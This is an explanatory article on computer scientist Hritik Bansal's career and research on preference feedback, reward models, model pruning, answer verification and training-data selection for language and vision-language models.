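# Hritik Bansal: career and research on feedback, training data and evaluation for AI models

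## Education, career and present position

Hritik Bansal is a computer scientist who studies the data used to train and evaluate AI models. He began a PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2021, under Kai-Wei Chang and Aditya Grover. During the PhD, he was a research intern at Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of his papers are about language models, or models that handle images and video as well as text. He tends to test whether a routine step in building such a model, such as asking people to score its answers, does what practitioners assume.

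A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, then train it further for the tasks they want it to do. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example inputs $x$ paired with desired outputs $y$ and adjust its parameters $\theta$ (the numbers inside the network) to raise the average of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the desired output given the input. The model learns to imitate the examples and can also pick up their flaws.

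With preference feedback, nobody has to write the ideal output. People or other models judge which answers are better, and developers use those judgements to train or evaluate a model. Training can involve far more answers than people have time to judge, so developers often use the judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then tune the first model to get high scores from the reward model.

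His recent work also involves chains of thought and vision-language models. A chain of thought is the written steps a model produces before its final answer, like a pupil's working on a maths paper. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text, so a user can show it a diagram and ask a question about it.

### From Delhi to Los Angeles

Bansal received a B.Tech., an undergraduate engineering degree, from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi in 2020. In his last spring there, he was a teaching assistant for a course on probability and stochastic processes, and he helped write up lecture notes on approximating kernel functions, which measure how similar two data points are. He then spent a year as an analyst at Goldman Sachs before moving to UCLA.

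His two supervisors work in different areas. Chang, a professor of computer science, works on machine learning and language. On his UCLA page, *Kai-Wei Chang*, he says his goal is to build systems that acquire knowledge automatically, including from unstructured text. Grover leads UCLA's Machine Intelligence group and works on generative models and sequential decision making, with applications in climate science, according to his homepage, *Aditya Grover*. He is also an IIT Delhi graduate and spent a year at FAIR, the Meta research lab where Bansal later interned.

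Both influences are visible in an undated biography on the *Hritik Bansal* page of Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. Bansal, then a graduate student at UCLA, gave his main research area as multimodal machine learning "for language, vision, and climate" and also listed large language models as an interest. The page has two talks, one on how well text-to-image models understand ethical instructions in plain language and the other on his work at Amazon.

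At UCLA, he led a 2023 study of how the form of preference feedback affects its results. He also worked on CleanCLIP, a method for removing planted triggers from image-and-text models, and VideoPhy, a test of whether generated videos follow everyday physics.

### Amazon and the 66-billion-parameter study

In 2022, Bansal interned at AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon's cloud business, where he worked with Karthik Gopalakrishnan, Saket Dingliwal, Sravan Bodapati, Katrin Kirchhoff and Dan Roth. They studied in-context learning, a language model's ability to do a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, or from none, without any change to its parameters. For example, given "dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks", a capable model continues with "quack". Larger models do this better, and in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked whether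 a large model needs all of its parts to do it. They took OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from a family Meta released as open replicas of GPT-3, scored its parts by their importance to 14 language tasks, and removed the least important ones. They could remove about 70% of its attention heads and about 20% of its feed-forward networks with little loss of accuracy.

An attention head lets the model bring information from earlier tokens to the one it is processing. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. OPT-66B has 64 layers, each with 72 heads and one feed-forward network, which makes 4,608 heads with 21.7 billion parameters between them and 64 feed-forward networks with 43.4 billion. For the feed-forward networks the team could afford the obvious test: delete one, rerun the task and see how far accuracy falls. For a component $C$ of model $M$ on dataset $D$,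 the importance score is

$$IS_C(D) = P_M(D) - P_{M \setminus C}(D),$$

where $P$ is accuracy and $M \setminus C$ is the model without that component. A negative score means the model does better without it.

Running that test 4,608 times for every task would have cost too much, so for the heads they used an estimate,

$$IS_h(D) = \mathbb{E}\left| A^h \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A^h} \right|,$$

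where $A^h$ is the output of head $h$ and $L$ is the model's loss, a measure of how improbable it finds the correct answer. The product is a first-order guess at how much the loss would move if the head's output went to zero. A single forward and backward pass over the data yields the scores for every head at once. The price is that the guess ignores how heads make up for one another, which matters once someone removes thousands of them.

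The team then pruned the model, removing the lowest-scoring parts first, 10% at a time, and measuring accuracy after each cut without retraining. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. The feed-forward networks were much less expendable. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy fell sharply after the team removed about 20% of them, and with one or five examples it did so after 10%. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward networks together eliminated some 24 billion parameters, over a third of the model, and lowered average accuracy with no examples by 5 percentage points, a small loss for a cut of that size. Oddly, accuracy without examples rose on two tasks, CB and WSC, after the model lost 70% of its heads. Both have very small test sets, so noise may explain much of the increase.

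The tasks mostly relied on the same heads. Bansal and colleagues found a positive correlation between the importance rankings for every pair of tasks. With no examples in the prompt, the ranking for COPA, a test of cause and effect, agreed least with the ranking for ReCoRD, a long reading-comprehension task. The rank correlation was only 0.13, but the two tasks still shared 71% of their top 30% of heads. The differences did affect performance. When the team used ReCoRD's ranking to prune the model for COPA, accuracy held until half the heads were removed, but had dropped sharply by 70%. A ranking averaged over all 14 tasks also worked well for MathQA, a set of maths questions not used to compute it, and less well for LAMBADA, a word-prediction task.

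They also looked for induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic had described earlier in smaller models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. The team tested every head in OPT-66B for matching and copying on repeated sequences of random tokens. A small set of heads, mostly in the upper layers, scored well on both and overlapped with the heads that mattered for the 14 tasks. The overlap was weaker for copying than for matching, because even unimportant heads could copy to some extent.

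It is less clear why so many parts of the model could be removed. In *Do large language models really need all those layers*, an Amazon Science article for general readers, the team concluded that OPT-66B "and quite likely other prominent LLMs are undertrained", meaning that the models had seen too little text for their size. The pruning results fit that explanation, but they also fit others. A well-trained network might have spare parts too, and the tests may not have needed the whole model, since none of the 14 tasks calls for a long written solution. However, the team acknowledged that removing parts greedily, in a fixed order, is not the best way to prune, so a better method might have removed more.

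Later work makes it unlikely that only OPT had this spare capacity. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed up to half the layers of some openly available models before scores on question-answering tests fell much. Their percentages are not comparable with the Amazon team's, because they removed whole layers rather than individual attention heads and then fine-tuned the models a little to repair the damage, which the Amazon team did not. But both teams found that they could remove much of a model with little effect on question answering.

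The conference version (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto that July. It is somewhat unusual among Bansal's papers because it examines the internal workings of an already trained model. Its suggested remedies were changes to training, however, and his next two internships also focused on training.

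### Google DeepMind and Meta

In 2024 Bansal worked at Google DeepMind with Arian Hosseini, Rishabh Agarwal, Vinh Q. Tran and Mehran Kazemi on training models with solutions written by other models. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found that a smaller, weaker model can be a better source of these solutions than a larger, stronger one on the same computing budget.

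During his internship at FAIR, Bansal studied similar questions for vision-language models. *HoneyBee* (Bansal, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of building a training set of images, questions and chains of thought, and uses the results to assemble one with 2.5 million examples. His co-authors were Devendra Singh Sachan, Gargi Ghosh, Wen-tau Yih and Ramakanth Pasunuru from Meta, and both of his UCLA supervisors. Bansal is the first author of all three internship papers, which in this field normally means that he did most of the work.

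### Teaching, mentoring and awards

In his first year at UCLA, Bansal was a teaching assistant for calculus and then for the computer science department's machine learning course. From autumn 2022 he mentored master's students and undergraduates on research projects, ten of them by late 2024. In 2024 he gave a talk on human preferences and AI alignment at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal.

CleanCLIP brought him his clearest honours. Grover announced that it had won the best paper award at a workshop on trustworthy and reliable large-scale machine learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The award covered only the workshop's papers, far fewer than the main conference's. The International Conference on Computer Vision then accepted the paper as an oral presentation, arguably the harder distinction to get, with an acceptance rate of 1.8%.

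### Present position

Bansal's last clearly documented affiliation is with UCLA, in March 2026. The version of *HoneyBee* dated 16 March gives his UCLA email address and lists him under both UCLA and FAIR, with a note that he did the work at Meta. He was then in the fifth year of his doctorate, when many American PhD students are close to finishing, so the affiliation may soon be out of date.

He was still publishing in June 2026, when he was tenth of fifty authors on *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports more than 100 controlled experiments on how to choose training data for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. The subject is close to his own research, but with so many authors, it is hard to tell from the paper what he contributed.

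## How answers are judged: ratings, rankings and written checks

Developers can collect preference feedback as ratings or rankings. With ratings, an annotator sees one answer at a time and gives it a score, say from 1 to 7. With rankings, the annotator sees two answers side by side and picks the better one. Ratings also imply a ranking, since an annotator who gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 has placed A first. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the two methods and found that they gave different results for nearly 60% of pairs.

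### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

They collected about 5,200 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write five answers to each. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then gave 24,600 ratings and 46,500 rankings. Models often pick whichever answer comes first, so the team asked for every ranking twice, in both orders, and recorded a tie if the choice changed. They also paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge 500 of the pairs. Four workers rated each answer, and four from a separate group ranked each pair. All the annotators had the same guidelines and were asked to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

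To compare the two methods, the team turned ratings into rankings. The answer with the higher score won, and equal scores counted as a tie. Three people judged each item, and the team used the rounded average of their scores for ratings and the majority vote for rankings.

In one case, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that included the word "peeling" and used the names PersonX and PersonY once each. Answer A asked which of the two was better at peeling oranges. Answer B told a rambling story about sharing an orange and then gave away the answer. Neither contained a blank. The raters gave A scores of 4, 4 and 5, which average 4.3 and round to 4. They gave B scores of 2, 1 and 2, which average 1.7 and round to 2, so A won by two points. But two of the three people who saw the answers side by side chose B, and one of them called A "kind of boring in comparison".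 The raters had mostly checked each answer against the instruction, while at least one of the rankers preferred the livelier answer.

| Ratings compared with rankings | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie under one method, a winner under the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the mismatch therefore involves ties, some of which the set-up produced. The form for human rankers included an instruction to use the "equal" option sparingly, whereas rounding average scores to a whole number makes ties common. GPT-3.5-Turbo could not declare a tie in a ranking, so its ties, 47% of pairs, are the cases where its choice depended on the order of the answers. More worryingly, where both methods produced a winner, people's ratings and rankings disagreed about a third of the time.

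Some of this mismatch is probably annotator noise, because people also disagree when they all use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the combined view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the human figures in the table give about 63% agreement between ratings and rankings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second figure combines three people's judgements on both sides, which should cancel some noise and raise agreement. Still, noise could explain a good part of the mismatch. The rate barely moved when the team repeated the analysis with different groups of three annotators, but pure noise would also give a stable rate.

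Two other results suggest that noise doesn't fully explain the disagreement between ratings and rankings. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and rankings disagreed even though it was a single annotator, run at a setting that minimises randomness. Among human annotators, the disagreements tended to involve answers with closer scores. The average gap between the two scores was 1.28 points when ratings and rankings picked opposite winners, compared with 1.58 when they picked the same one. Annotators apparently use different criteria when two answers are close.

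GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B are now outdated, but newer judges have similar problems. *TrustJudge* (2025) named the mismatch "score-comparison inconsistency" and proposed ways to reduce it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's rankings went against its own majority verdict. The study had only 29 tasks, with deliberately well-matched answers, and the instability varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but one question reached 56%. The judges also kept picking winners when their average scores for the two answers were almost equal.

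*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the close pairs behind most of the inconsistency in judgements are often the ones that matter least for ranking the models overall. The inconsistency is therefore less of a concern for leaderboards, which average over many comparisons, than for reward models, which learn from the individual judgements.

### What reward models learn from each

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. They had too few human judgements to train on: 6,000 had cost $1,000, while the model's 71,000 cost $750. For ratings, they rescaled each score to a number $a'$ between 0 and 1 and minimised the squared error

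$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'\right)^2\right],$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the reward model's output for answer $y$ to instruction $x$, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. For rankings they dropped the ties and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_\ell)\right)\right],$$

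where $g$ is the second reward model, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_\ell$ the losing one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so the model learns which answer is better without ever seeing by how much.

They then had Alpaca-7B write 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest. Judges compared the chosen answers with those from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. When people judged by ranking, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's choice 39.2% and the rankings model's choice 45.1%. When people judged by rating, the order reversed, with the ratings model improving on a random answer by 5.0 percentage points and the rankings model by 4.3. In both cases, the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback as the judges gave did better.

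But the human evidence for this is lopsided. The rankers had a clear favourite, while the raters' preference was only 0.7 points over 553 instructions. The reversal is clearer in a follow-up that used a different reward model, RoBERTa-Large, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. There the ratings model won 47.7% to 42.0% under rating, and the rankings model won 47.3% to 43.9% under ranking. To check whether the two loss functions were responsible, the team converted the ratings into rankings and trained on both sets with the same loss, and the bias remained. When they fine-tuned Alpaca on the winning answers instead of picking from 64 answers each time, the bias shrank to about a point in each direction.

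This is probably because people's and models' judgments depend on somewhat different qualities when they score one answer than when they compare two. A reward model trained on rankings learns to favor the qualities that win comparisons, and a later judge who also compares answers rewards those same qualities. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't identify the qualities. A developer who trains on rankings and also evaluates with them will probably overestimate the improvement.

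Later work identified some of those qualities. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the losing answer from pairs in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and had a model rewrite it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The rewrite changed the preferences of four open models acting as judges in about 35% of cases when they compared answers side by side, and in 9% when they scored answers separately. When two answers were equally good, the judges gave them identical scores at least 85% of the time but declared a tie in at most 7% of side-by-side comparisons.

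Some of that stability may arise because a judge that gives nearly everything the same score will rarely change its preference. But the scores still separated answers that followed formatting instructions from ones that broke them, even when the bad answers sounded confident. Ratings therefore look like the safer choice for AI judges assessing checkable qualities, such as following instructions. The case for rankings is stronger when a score is hard to assign, as with a poem in the style of Shakespeare.

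### Comparing answers to different instructions

Rankings normally compare two answers to the same instruction. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues questioned this practice in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024). They asked annotators to compare answers to different instructions and say which answered its own instruction better. For example, one person asks why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and the answer suggests dry skin and recommends a bath. Another asks for a chili recipe, and the answer is a muddled refusal. Both answers had lost to a rival in ordinary rankings, but when the two were compared with each other, the annotator preferred the one about the dog. Bansal also gave a talk at Mila in 2024, *Dissecting Human Preferences for Human-AI Alignment*.

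Human and AI annotators preferred one answer over the other in 71% of comparisons between two earlier winners or two earlier losers. When they compared an earlier winner with an earlier loser, they failed to prefer the winner 48% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that preferences depend on context, but it would happen even if every answer had a fixed quality, because a mediocre answer can beat a terrible one and still be worse than a good answer that lost to an excellent one. Ordinary rankings don't record how good the answers in each pair were.

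To train on these comparisons, the team extended direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on rankings, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(R^w \mid I)}{p_{\text{ref}}(R^w \mid I)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(R^\ell \mid I)}{p_{\text{ref}}(R^\ell \mid I)}\right)\right].$$

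Here $I$ is the instruction, $R^w$ the chosen answer and $R^\ell$ the rejected one. The model in training assigns probability $p_\theta$, and a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, assigns $p_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ (0.1 in the main experiments) controls how much the differences count. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

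Joint preference optimization (JPO) replaces the probability of an answer given its instruction with the probability of the two together. Let

$$u(R, I) = \log p_\theta(R, I) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(R, I)$$

measure how far training has raised the log-probability of an instruction-answer pair. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\left[u(R_i^w, I_i) - u(R_j^\ell, I_j)\right]\right)\right].$$

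The subscripts $i$ and $j$ indicate that the chosen and rejected pairs can come from different examples. Since $p(R, I) = p(R \mid I)\,p(I)$, each $u$ splits into the DPO term and a term for the instruction alone. If the instructions are the same, the instruction terms cancel and JPO becomes DPO. If they differ, the terms stay, and the model can lower its loss a little by making the chosen pair's instruction more probable, without improving its answers.

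The team trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on rankings from GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged the trained model's answers against the reference answers in two datasets, one of Reddit post summaries and the other of conversations with an assistant.

| Training method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
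| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on conversations. It had about twice as many comparisons to learn from, but that explains little of its lead on summaries, which was still 4.2 points when both methods had the same number. KTO, which doesn't need paired answers, came closer, within 1.5 points of JPO on summaries. On AlpacaEval 2, a broader test, JPO led DPO by 1.8 points. Given Bansal's earlier findings, using one model as both annotator and judge may well have inflated all the gains over supervised fine-tuning, though it should affect DPO and JPO about equally.

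Developers can get more feedback from the answers they already have, since a thousand instruction-answer pairs allow almost 500,000 comparisons. Most would be redundant, as the win rate on summaries changed by less than a point between 4,000 and 9,000 comparisons. Some would make little sense, such as one between a fried rice recipe and a reply to someone who wants to steal a neighbour's wifi. Bansal and colleagues left open how to choose the useful ones.

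### Voting or checking

After training, a model can give feedback on its own work while it answers a maths problem. The simplest method is self-consistency, in which the model samples many solutions and the most common final answer is chosen. Another method uses a generative verifier, which writes out a check of each solution before judging whether it is correct. The developer can sample several checks per solution, average the verdicts and keep the solution with the highest score. Earlier studies, including one that Bansal co-wrote, compared the two methods using the same number of solutions for each, without counting the compute used for the checks. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) instead compared them using equal compute, much as Bansal had done for training data. He shared first authorship with Nishad Singhi and Arian Hosseini.

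Generating a token costs roughly $2P$ arithmetic operations for a model with $P$ parameters. If one model writes both the solutions and the checks, the cost of $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each is proportional to

$$C(S,V) = S(1 + \lambda V),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. With $\lambda = 2$, four solutions with two checks each cost $4 \times (1 + 2 \times 2) = 20$, so the same budget would buy a vote among 20 solutions. With 32 checks each, the four solutions cost 260.

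The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, which the team fine-tuned to write checks, on 128 problems from MATH, a set of school competition questions. At equal numbers of solutions, the verifier looked excellent, matching self-consistency with a quarter as many. At equal compute it lost on small budgets, and needed 8 times as much compute to catch up. Self-consistency stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and the verifier eventually beat its best result by 3.8%, using 128 times the compute. Other models and tests gave the same general picture with very different break-even points:

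| Model and test | Compute needed to match voting | Largest gain reported | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |

AIME is a harder competition, and the gain there fits a wider pattern, as the verifier's relative improvement reached 30% on the hardest MATH problems. Checking is therefore worth considering when more votes no longer help and there is compute to spare, especially if the problems are hard.

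Anyone who uses checks must split the compute budget between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.57}$, and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks on each. For the other two models, the best split shifted further towards solutions, which makes sense because checking can't help when every solution is wrong.

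These break-even points depend heavily on the verifier. Singhi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt to reach the same accuracy. They also had each model check its own solutions, with or without fine-tuning, which may be close to the worst case. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that checking helped least when a model judged its own work and most when the verifier came from a different model family. Newer reasoning models had little to gain from checking their own finished work, perhaps because they already check it while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found no benefit from a bigger verifier when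 the solutions came from a strong model or the problems were very easy or very hard.

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), Montgomery, Tan and colleagues trained a small model to output a single score for each solution, which takes less compute than a written check. Scoring 32 solutions added only 2% to the compute used to generate them. On AIME 2025, picking the top-scoring solution did worse than voting, 60.8% against 66.6%, but adding up the scores behind each answer and picking the highest total reached 68.8%. For example, if three solutions give 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, a plain vote picks 12, but the totals of 0.7 and 1.7 favour 15. Methods of this kind beat written checks until the compute budget slightly exceeded the amount needed to generate 32 solutions, above which written checks could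 do better. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) also combines votes with verifier scores, and estimates that two verifiers could share most of their computation if they read identical text.

The compute formula also leaves out the text that a verifier reads. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) studies a verifier that checks proofs step by step, using 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem. That is equivalent to about 8 solutions from Qwen3-14B if only output is counted, or 19 if input is included. The study compared the verifier with a vote among 8 solutions, and either method could decline to answer. Over three runs, the verifier was right on 92 of the 105 answers it accepted, and the vote was right on 29 of 35. The verifier's accepted answers were about 5 percentage points more accurate, but there were too few problems to show which method is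 better.

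## Choosing training data for reasoning models

Bansal had already compared teacher models using equal compute at Google DeepMind in 2024. A teacher model writes example solutions for training another model, and developers usually pick the strongest one their budget allows. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal and colleagues found that a weaker teacher had an advantage, which they attributed to the extra solutions it could write with the same compute.

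### More solutions for the same compute

At $2P$ operations per token, $S$ solutions of $W$ tokens to each of $n$ problems cost $n \times S \times W \times 2P$. When two models have the same budget and write solutions of the same length, everything cancels except their sizes:

$$S_{\text{small}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}\, S_{\text{large}}.$$

The team generated solutions with two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 9 and 27 billion parameters. With the same compute, the smaller model could write three solutions for every one from the larger. It wrote 3 per problem against the larger model's 1 on a low compute budget, and 30 against 10 on a high one. The problems came from MATH and from GSM-8K, a set of school word problems. The team discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and used the rest to fine-tune the older Gemma-7B and the two Gemma 2 models. Training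 ran for a fixed number of steps, so the larger dataset didn't lead to more training.

They measured the data in three ways. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution. If a problem has $M$ solutions and $c$ of them are correct, the chance that a random $k$ of them include a correct one is

$$1 - \binom{M-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{M}{k},$$

and coverage is the average of this over all problems. With four solutions, one of them correct, and $k = 2$, the chance is $1 - 3/6$, or one half. Diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem. The false positive rate is the share of the remaining solutions that have the right final answer but faulty reasoning.

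| Advantage of the 9B model's data over the 27B model's | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM-8K, low budget | GSM-8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 11% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Diversity | 86% | 125% | 134% | 158% |
| Accuracy of Gemma-7B after training | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy of the 9B model after training | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | about 0 |
| Accuracy of the 27B model after training | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

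The accuracy gains are relative, so a 6% gain from 40% accuracy would be 2.4 percentage points. They are modest but all in the same direction. The last row is the most surprising, since the 27B model improved more when trained on a weaker model's solutions than on its own.

An equally accurate model that generated three times as many solutions would have raised diversity by up to 200%. The actual rises were smaller, which suggests that the 9B model was right less often per attempt but made up for it with more attempts. When the team took one solution per problem from each model, the 27B model was the better teacher. Earlier studies had compared teachers that way, which probably contributed to strong teachers' reputation.

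Generating more solutions per problem helps by increasing both coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct solution) and diversity (the number of different correct solutions per problem). The team trained models on all the correct solutions from 30 attempts per problem, then on only one correct solution per problem from those attempts, then on the correct solutions from a single attempt. Accuracy fell at each step. The exact coverage is unclear, because the paper gives 43% for the 30-attempt MATH data in one place and 70.7% in another. The 9B model's advantage as a teacher also depends on the number of training problems. With only 500 MATH problems, it grew to 12.9% for Gemma-7B and 11.4% for the 9B model itself.

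The largest gains came from two of Google's commercial models. Google had not published their sizes, so the team matched them by price. In August 2024, a million output tokens cost \$10.50 from Gemini 1.5 Pro and \$0.30 from the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the same money bought 35 Flash solutions for each Pro solution. Flash covered 81% of the MATH problems and Pro 61%, and Gemma-7B did 31.6% better, in relative terms, when trained on Flash's data than on Pro's. Even training on five Flash solutions per problem, at about a seventh of the cost, beat training on one from Pro. Prices reflect commercial decisions as well as compute, so this result is about money, which is the budget that matters to most developers.

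### Right answers by wrong steps

Checking the final answer doesn't catch a solution that reaches the right answer by luck. One MATH problem asks for the probability that the numbers on three dice multiply to 180. The dice must show a five and two sixes, in any of three orders, so the answer is 3/216, or 1/72. One generated solution used 1, 3 and 6, which multiply to 18, and counted only three of their six orders. It also arrived at 1/72, so it would have passed the check and gone into the training set.

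Bansal and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen solutions from each model and found that the weaker teacher, the 9B model, had a false positive rate 7% higher on MATH and 2% higher on GSM-8K. The sample was small, but Gemini 1.5 Pro checked 500 solutions and gave similar estimates.

If students copy bad reasoning, models trained on the 9B model's solutions should also produce more false positives. The team had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the trained models' solutions three times and averaged the results. The rates were about the same whichever teacher had written the data, for both the Gemma pair and the Gemini pair, so the objection fails for these models. Gemini's judgements also contain errors, but these could hide a difference only if they favoured one group of students.

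The answer key seems to matter more. Without one, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions ended in a wrong answer, and after a model filtered them, about 25% of the remaining solutions were still wrong. With or without this filtering, the 27B model was a slightly better teacher. Flash kept its advantage over Pro without an answer key, although two of the three students did better with five unfiltered Flash solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more bad ones. The results for code were also mixed. On the high budget, Gemma-7B learned more from the 27B model's solutions, while the 9B model learned more from its own. The case for a weaker teacher is therefore strongest for maths problems with known answers.

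### HoneyBee

At Meta, Bansal and colleagues built HoneyBee, a training set for vision-language models. They used the same teacher, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, to write all the chains of thought, and varied the rest of the data. They trained Meta's Perception Language Models (PLMs) with 3 and 8 billion parameters on each version, and compared the versions by average accuracy on five tests, mostly of maths with diagrams, charts or tables.

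They first compared six existing datasets as sources of images and questions. ViRL gave the highest average score, 40.1%, and MMK12 the lowest, 36.0%. Differences in dataset size may account for some of the gap, but ViRL scored highest with only 23,600 examples, compared with 50,000 from some of the others. Mixing ViRL with the other datasets lowered the average to between 38.2% and 38.6%.

Next, the team tried to improve ViRL with nine interventions, most of them based on earlier research. Only two helped.

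| Change to the ViRL data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1% |
| Add text-only reasoning problems | 43.1% |
| Put a description of the image before each solution | 41.4% |
| Print the question inside the image | 38.8% |
| Rotate, crowd or blend half the images | 38.5% |
| Drop questions Scout can answer without the image | 36.5% |
| Keep only the longer half of the solutions | 36.4% |
| Drop questions Scout can answer from a description | 35.6% |
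| Expand questions to ten answer options | 34.6% |
| Balance the levels of difficulty | 34.6% |

The paper labels the two improvements 3.3 and 7.5 percentage points, but those are relative gains. The actual differences are 1.3 and 3.0 points.

The filters also look worse in this table than they were, because they shrank the dataset. Dropping the questions that Scout could answer without the image removed 42% of the examples, and dropping those it could answer from a description removed 55%. In a separate experiment, a model trained on half of the original data scored 37.6%. Compared with that similar-sized dataset, these two filters and the length filter lowered the score by one or two points. The text-only problems added data, so some of their gain may come from quantity alone.

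Descriptions work by making the student write down what is in the image before it reasons. In one example, the image is a table of the minutes a boy spent on homework each day. The training text first states the table's contents, then adds 38, 38 and 35 to get 111 minutes for Sunday to Tuesday. Oddly, the method worked best when Scout wrote the description and the solution separately. When Scout was given the description while solving the problem, the average fell to 37.8%, below the score with no descriptions.

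In the last stage, the team scaled up the dataset. Accuracy rose with more images, more questions per image and more solutions per question, so the team used Scout to generate more questions and solutions. Scout wrote 16 solutions to each original ViRL question, and the team kept the correct ones, about 400,000. Scout also wrote 14 new questions per image. These had no answer key, so the team sampled four solutions to each, accepted an answer if at least three agreed (a strict form of self-consistency), and kept the solutions that reached it, which added about a million more. The team attached descriptions to these solutions and added another million text-only problems, bringing HoneyBee to 2.5 million examples based on only 28,000 different images and 350,000 different questions.

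The team then trained PLMs of three sizes on the full dataset and tested them on ten benchmarks, five of which it had not used to choose the data.

| Size | Average before training | Average with HoneyBee | Best rival's average | Benchmarks on which a rival scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.9% | 36.2% | 28.3% (InternVL-3-1B) | MATH500 |
| 3B | 33.8% | 46.2% | 42.6% (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | MathVista, MMMU-Pro, HallusionBench, MATH500 |
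| 8B | 34.6% | 49.8% | 48.5% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | MathVision, MMMU-Pro, MATH500 |

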